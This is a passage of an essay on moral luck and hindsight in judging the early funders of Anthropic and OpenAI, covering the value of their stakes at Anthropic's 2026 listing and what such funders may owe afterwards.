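The customers never agreed to the gamble, so for them it was brute luck. They also missed most of the gain. EconoTimes estimated that the estate's stake would have been worth $117.6 billion at the listing, which looks too high compared with Tallinn's holding. Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million over both rounds and holds shares worth $15.6 billion. Each dollar he spent in the Series A bought 4.4 times as many shares as a dollar spent in the Series B, and FTX invested only in the Series B.

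| If Tallinn put this much into the Series A | FTX's stake at the issue price |
|---|---|
| $2 million | About $117 billion |
| $10 million | About $83 billion |
| $30 million | About $48 billion |
| All $60 million | About $30 billion |

This assumes that he sold nothing and that the shares from both rounds converted on equal terms. He led a round of $124 million, so he probably invested much more than $2 million. The stake would more plausibly have been worth between $30 billion and $80 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than twenty times what the creditors received. The estate's lawyers sold early because their job was to return money to customers, and it would be unfair to call that a blunder now.

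Theft aside, Bankman-Fried's money may have done more than any other funder's to make Anthropic a competitor. Seven months before ChatGPT, Anthropic was a company of 40 people with no product, seeking half a billion dollars, and few investors would have paid that for shares without a vote. Those shares gave him no way to restrain the company, so he couldn't defend his investment as Tallinn defends his, by saying that he wanted a voice. After FTX collapsed, Anthropic kept the money and only the ownership of the shares changed. Charities fared worse. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that grants from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, were clawed back.

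### Profit mistaken for foresight

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 and its founders sold another 23 million, for the total of $81.3 billion that Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Totals above $100 billion also count the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic planned to place privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WLRN, 2026: *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*).

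Forbes estimates that Tallinn holds 1.15% of the company, worth $15.6 billion, which implies a total value of about $1.36 trillion. WLRN values the company at around $1.5 trillion, which would make the same stake worth $17 billion. The two valuations probably differ because the sources count different numbers of employee options and unissued shares. Mint notes that Tallinn's exact stake is undisclosed, and Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of it differ by billions of euros. On Forbes's figures, the stake was worth about $21 billion when trading opened at $111.50 and $18.3 billion when it closed at $97.17.

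The press took the profit as proof of insight. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credits Tallinn, the Estonian billionaire, with predicting Anthropic's power, but the article concedes that nobody at the time could have guessed how fast the business would grow. It also treats the whole $124 million round as Tallinn's own money. Kornaraki's headline makes the opposite mistake by calling Hogarth unlucky. He gave up shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and he did avoid it. If Anthropic had collapsed in 2024, the same sale would have looked shrewd, though it would have been just as honest.

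The profit required little foresight. Tallinn's shares are worth about 260 times what he paid. Suppose that in 2021 an investor thought Anthropic would return either 260 times the money or nothing, and wanted to match, on average, an investment growing 10% a year. Over five and a half years that investment would multiply the money by about 1.7, so the shares were worth buying if the chance of success was above 0.65%, or about 1 in 150. Someone who was 99% sure that Anthropic would fail could sensibly have bought them. Tallinn had said in 2018 that the plan of AGI start-ups almost never works, and his purchase three years later does not show that he had changed his mind.

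The profit also doesn't show whether Tallinn's investment achieved its purpose. Tallinn says he invested to make AI safer, but the share price reflects how much investors expect Anthropic to earn, and a lab could earn a great deal by ignoring safety and outrunning its rivals. Admirers who defend the 2021 decision by pointing to the fortune are citing the commercial success that the critics complain about. Dai's decision to decline likewise deserves credit for its reasons, not for the size of the fortune he missed. On Forbes's figures, he gave up about $26 million for every $100,000 he might have invested, but he did not know that when he declined.

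### What each position concludes

Rosebury would judge the investors by how well they inquired, so the verdicts would be the same if Anthropic had gone bankrupt in 2022. Tallinn did fairly well, because he looked for objections, went to the people most likely to make them and considered whether his money would be replaced. Rosebury would fault him for relying on a claim about venture capital that fit poorly with his own view of the founders, and for letting his name attract people to Anthropic without publishing his doubts. These faults are modest compared with those of an investor who never asked, but the stakes were as high as they could be, and Tallinn had ten years' more evidence than when he invested in DeepMind. Dai's decision is easier to defend because it relied on less guesswork. There is too little evidence to judge Moskovitz or Hassabis.

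Zimmerman would agree about the blame and add that Tallinn is responsible for more than Dai, because Tallinn helped set up one of the leading labs. How much more depends on whether other investors were ready to take his place, and FTX is probably responsible for more than either. Rosen would find little to blame in Tallinn unless Tallinn had privately concluded that he ought to refuse and then invested anyway, and nothing Tallinn has written suggests that.

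Otsuka and Moore would let the result count against Tallinn only in proportion to some fault, and the faults Rosebury finds are small. If the race ends badly, they could say that the outcome made his carelessness about the signal more blameworthy. But they would need to show that the signal as well as the money contributed to that outcome, and Tallinn himself doesn't know whether the signal helped Anthropic recruit.

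Nagel would judge Tallinn more severely than the others if things go wrong, because Tallinn had described the danger himself before he invested. In May 2021 Tallinn could have written down the judgement he would deserve if things went well and the one he would deserve if they went badly, and in 2025 he admitted that he still did not know which would apply. That sort of luck would hardly affect how Dai is judged. If Anthropic turns out to have made the race safer, he will have missed the chance to help, but few people would reproach him for it. A view that judges those who act by the results, and hardly blames those who abstain, gives people worried about AI a reason to stay out of AI labs even when they might do some good there. That is a drawback of accepting Nagel's view, though it doesn't make the view false.

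## What funders owe once the result is known

Even if Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai are both blameless, their positions now differ. Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic, so people can reasonably ask him, but not Dai, to explain that decision and to say what he will do with the money.

Bernard Williams explains this kind of difference with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers regret the death, but the driver regrets it as something he did. Williams calls the driver's feeling agent-regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its central thought is that things would have been much better if one had acted otherwise, and it has its own kind of expression, such as wanting to compensate those one harmed. A passer-by may grieve for the family without feeling any need to visit them. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not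 his fault, but Williams thought they would also have some doubts about a driver who agreed too quickly.

The philosopher Susan Wolf builds an account of good character on that doubt. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even when the consequences were not one's fault. She compares it to generosity, because a person who has it gives more than justice requires. If a guest stumbles on a loose floorboard and breaks a vase, a good guest offers to pay. A good host probably refuses, but would think less of a guest who just pointed at the floorboard.

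David Enoch, who denies that results affect blame, treats taking responsibility as an act. On his account, people can take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, as a parent may for a child's bad behaviour. Doing so makes them answerable for those things, much as a promise creates a new obligation. Enoch adds that morality sometimes requires this. The lorry driver is not to blame for the death, but he would be to blame for refusing to take responsibility for it.

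Wolf and Enoch therefore disagree about how strongly a critic can condemn a funder who is indifferent to the result. On Wolf's view, the funder lacks a virtue but has not broken a duty, because nobody can demand generosity. On Enoch's view, the funder may be doing something wrong now, however good the original decision was.

### Whether greater regret implies greater blame

Michael Moore would reject this position because he thinks people who ought to blame themselves more also deserve more blame. Darren Domsky makes a related objection to Wolf. He says people judge the driver who kills a child to be more blameworthy than a lucky driver, as well as wanting him to feel worse, and Wolf has to explain that judgement too.

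The best reply to Moore is the innocent lorry driver, who ought to feel much worse than an onlooker, though hardly anyone thinks he deserves blame. Moore can answer that a negligent driver who kills ought to feel guiltier, not just sadder, than one who gets home safely. But Kneer and Machery found that most people blame a lucky and an unlucky wrongdoer equally once they compare them. Domsky's claim fits people who hear only one story better than it fits people who hear both.

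Henning Jensen suggested in 1984 that two equally careless people may deserve the same blame even if only the one who causes harm owes compensation. Everyone takes some risks, he argued, and nobody could live by a standard that treated every careless act as if it had ended in a death. But he thought that requiring compensation from those who do cause harm helps to restore their integrity.

Moore and Jensen would disagree about a careless funder. Moore would say that the bad result makes the funder more blameworthy, whereas Jensen would say that it only makes compensation appropriate. Their dispute does not have to be settled for a careful funder, who is in the innocent driver's position.

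### From the driver to the funder

The lorry driver knows that he killed the child, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's first investors made the AI race worse. Tallinn therefore lacks the thought central to agent-regret, that he caused the harm, and can feel that regret at most conditionally. Moskovitz is even further from agent-regret, because he doubts that his grant to OpenAI sped anything up, and his reported worry that AI is advancing too fast for society is one any informed onlooker might have.

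A funder has more to answer for than the driver in another respect, though. Nobody would call the driver's delivery trip a gamble with children's lives, but Tallinn and Open Philanthropy knowingly bet on a technology they thought could kill people who had no say in the matter. In Otsuka's terms, the result is option luck for the funders but brute luck for the public. That gives the public a claim to an explanation even if the bet was reasonable.

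| What people could ask of a funder | What the request rests on | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the original reasoning | The funder took a risk that fell on others | No |
| Publication of what the funder learned | Other funders face similar choices | No |
| A change of policy | The result is evidence about the next decision | No, though ignoring the evidence is a new fault |
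| Use of any remaining influence | The funder can still affect the lab or its regulators | No |
| Care over conflicts of interest | Shares give their owner a reason to judge the lab kindly | No |
| An apology for the decision | The funder decided badly | Yes |
| Compensation as a matter of justice | The funder decided badly and somebody suffered for it | Yes |

People should use hindsight freely only when changing policy. Ms Russel, the strawberry farmer, did nothing wrong if she reasonably skipped flood protection in the first season, but she would be negligent if she skipped it again after a flood had raised the best estimate of the risk. Likewise, anyone who now buys influence through a board seat or a small shareholding has to consider both Google's ethics board, which a donor in 2017 already knew about, and the failed attempt by OpenAI's directors to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

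Asking a blameless investor to give up the profit is the hardest request to justify, because profit is a poor guide to what an investor changed. A dollar in Anthropic's Series A bought far more shares than a dollar in the Series B, although the Series B money probably did more to turn Anthropic into a competitor. A rule that made funders pay in proportion to their gains would charge the wrong ones most, and would charge donors nothing because they have no shares. A better reason for investors to part with their gains is that owning them distorts judgement, however careful the investor was.

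### Tallinn after Plan A

By April 2023, Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. That month he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern and their reluctance to act on it publicly, for example by signing the open letter that asked for a pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn concluded that governments should cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model.

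This was a real change of mind, and he announced it while he owned part of one of the labs he was criticising. He stopped relying on investors to restrain the labs and turned to governments, but in 2025 he still described his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. These positions can be consistent if he now holds the shares mainly to fund safety work. In that case, the influence he had hoped to have within the company does little to justify his investment, and the justification depends more on the claim that others would have supplied the money.

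His warnings have since become much starker. In 2026 he told Hsu that people might be heading for a self-sustaining AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. Late that year he told the BBC that no government had grasped what was coming. Unless governments act, he said, "I expect human extinction in the next few years," according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'*. He called for a global moratorium on training new models, arguing that existing ones already help to develop their successors. ERR's *Jaan Tallinn*, the Estonian public broadcaster's account of the same interview, adds that he would let people keep using today's models until everyone was ready to take the next steps more carefully.

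A ban on training would leave Anthropic's current products on the market while stopping newcomers from catching up. ERR reports that critics have dismissed similar calls from the industry as attempts by the big developers to protect their lead. That suspicion is fair in general but does not fit Tallinn very well. Investors who valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars were paying for growth, so a ban would probably cut the value of his shares. He also praised the Trump administration for stopping the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which would be odd if he were only protecting his money.

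Tallinn has ways to be heard besides his shares. An official biography for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), lists a past place on the European Commission's expert group on AI and a seat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Anthropic has done only a small part of what he wants. Hindustan Times reports that in November Amodei delayed the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using any advanced new model to help build its successors. No public evidence connects either step with Tallinn.

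His forecast is also a problem for his own policy of investing now and giving later. He conceded in 2025 that this policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon. If he now expects disaster within a few years, the money he can't yet spend is worth much less to the cause he is saving it for. He could respond by borrowing against the shares or by giving away more of his other wealth now, and he could say whether he has done so without admitting any fault.

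### The review of the OpenAI grant

When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it said it planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. These were good questions to write down before the result was known. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum later searched for the review and asked other readers for help, but nobody produced it, and no published version seems to have appeared since.

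Open Philanthropy's database listed no further grant to OpenAI, and the participant guessed from this that the answers had been disappointing. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had created its for-profit arm two years into the grant and needed donations less after that. Either could explain why there was no further grant. Open Philanthropy had planned a review but had not promised to publish it, so it may have done a thorough one and kept it private.

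The nearest public substitute is Holden Karnofsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karnofsky granted that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force highly debatable. He thought it had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also separated the grant from the lab, since much of the point of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

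His comparison with a company that never existed applies the displacement argument to a whole lab, and nobody can check it. His point about early decisions bears directly on the second question of 2017, but he said only that the involvement had had benefits, without naming a decision that his presence had changed. He added that philanthropists can't avoid unintended consequences but can do their homework. Rosebury would agree, but readers haven't seen this funder's homework and so can't judge it.

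Karnofsky was defending his own grant, so he had a reason to speak well of it. But he now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, as Transformer notes in an article disclosing that Transformer receives funding from Open Philanthropy's successor. Praising OpenAI did not help Anthropic, so that part of what he said deserves a little more trust.

The missing review matters more now that Open Philanthropy offers free advice to other large donors. It began doing so in November 2025, when it took the name Coefficient Giving. Such donors had already given more than $300 million on its recommendations, mostly to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. More donors are on the way. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their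 shares, worth $112 billion at the issue price, and that many employees will be free to sell or give away most of theirs next spring. Some of these people will be asked to pay for a seat near the top of a powerful organisation. A few pages on what $30 million bought at OpenAI would help them, whether it bought a great deal or nothing.

The lack of a published review does not prove that the grant was careless. But the duty to publish what one has learned does not depend on fault, so neither the success nor the failure of the grant excuses silence. Confidentiality may be a partial excuse, since a director owes the organisation some discretion.

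### What Moskovitz did with his shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have gone further than Tallinn in dealing with the profit. Early in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, which valued the stake at about $500 million that November. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

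They did this well before the listing, and the company's value rose several times over in between, so the shares they gave up are probably worth billions now. Their personal sacrifice was smaller than that suggests, because they had already promised to give away most of their fortune. The main change is that neither can now be accused of wanting Anthropic to prosper in order to get richer.

Tuna and Moskovitz still have some conflict of interest, because the vehicle will have more to give if Anthropic does well, and they also fund research, policy advocacy and lobbying that try to shape what Anthropic and OpenAI do. An official who hears from a group they fund might want to know this. Ian Hogarth removed his conflict completely by selling, but he gave up any later gain, for himself or for charity. The couple's solution keeps the gain for charity, and the conflict that remains is easy to disclose.

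Moskovitz has said more about his worries than about his reasons for investing. In a June 2023 interview, published in French by News 24 as *Dustin Moskovitz d'Asana est optimiste sur l'IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, he said that he saw a large risk in AI and spent a lot of time thinking about it. By then Open Philanthropy had made more than 170 grants in the field, worth over $300 million, or about ten times its grant to OpenAI. That was a serious use of his remaining money and influence. But he has published no account of why he bought Anthropic shares in 2021, what he thought they would do to the race, or how much he relied on Karnofsky's advice.

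### Why later interviews are weak evidence

Most of what is known about these funders' reasons comes from what they said afterwards, and hindsight can distort a funder's memory as well as a critic's judgement. Fischhoff and Beyth tested this in the 1970s. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked the same people to recall their answers. When people believed an outcome had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. They had no reason to lie and were recalling their own numbers from a few weeks or months before, whereas the funders are looking back over years at decisions that have made them famous or rich.

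Hindsight bias may lead a funder whose lab became important to remember having expected it, which makes a lucky guess look like foresight. If the race goes badly, a funder may remember more unease than they felt at the time, which makes the decision look more troubled, and more aware of the risks, than it was. By the time Tallinn told Semafor that he had been of two minds about Anthropic, two years had passed and ChatGPT had come out. He may well have felt that way in 2021, but he declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed when Amodei was leaving OpenAI.

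Interviews also lose detail. Karnofsky told Patel that he thought the grant was made in 2016, a few months before Open Philanthropy announced it. He may have been thinking of the negotiations, and the slip is harmless, but nobody would make it with the paperwork in hand. A more serious problem comes where he ranks the grant against others. Taken literally, the transcript has him saying that he does not regard it as one of the better ones, and then that it was not one of the worse ones. He probably meant that it was one of the better ones, but a stray word leaves the most important sentence of his verdict in doubt.

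Anyone judging these funders should give the most weight to documents from before the result, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation of its OpenAI grant and the questions it set itself. Statements made after the decision but before the boom, like Musk's 2014 remarks on why he had invested in DeepMind, should come next. Recent interviews should count least, unless the speaker is saying something against their own interest. Moskovitz was right to check his old messages before he defended the OpenAI grant. If he and Tallinn published their emails and notes from the spring of 2021, with other people's private information removed, readers could compare the two men's memories with what they wrote at the time.
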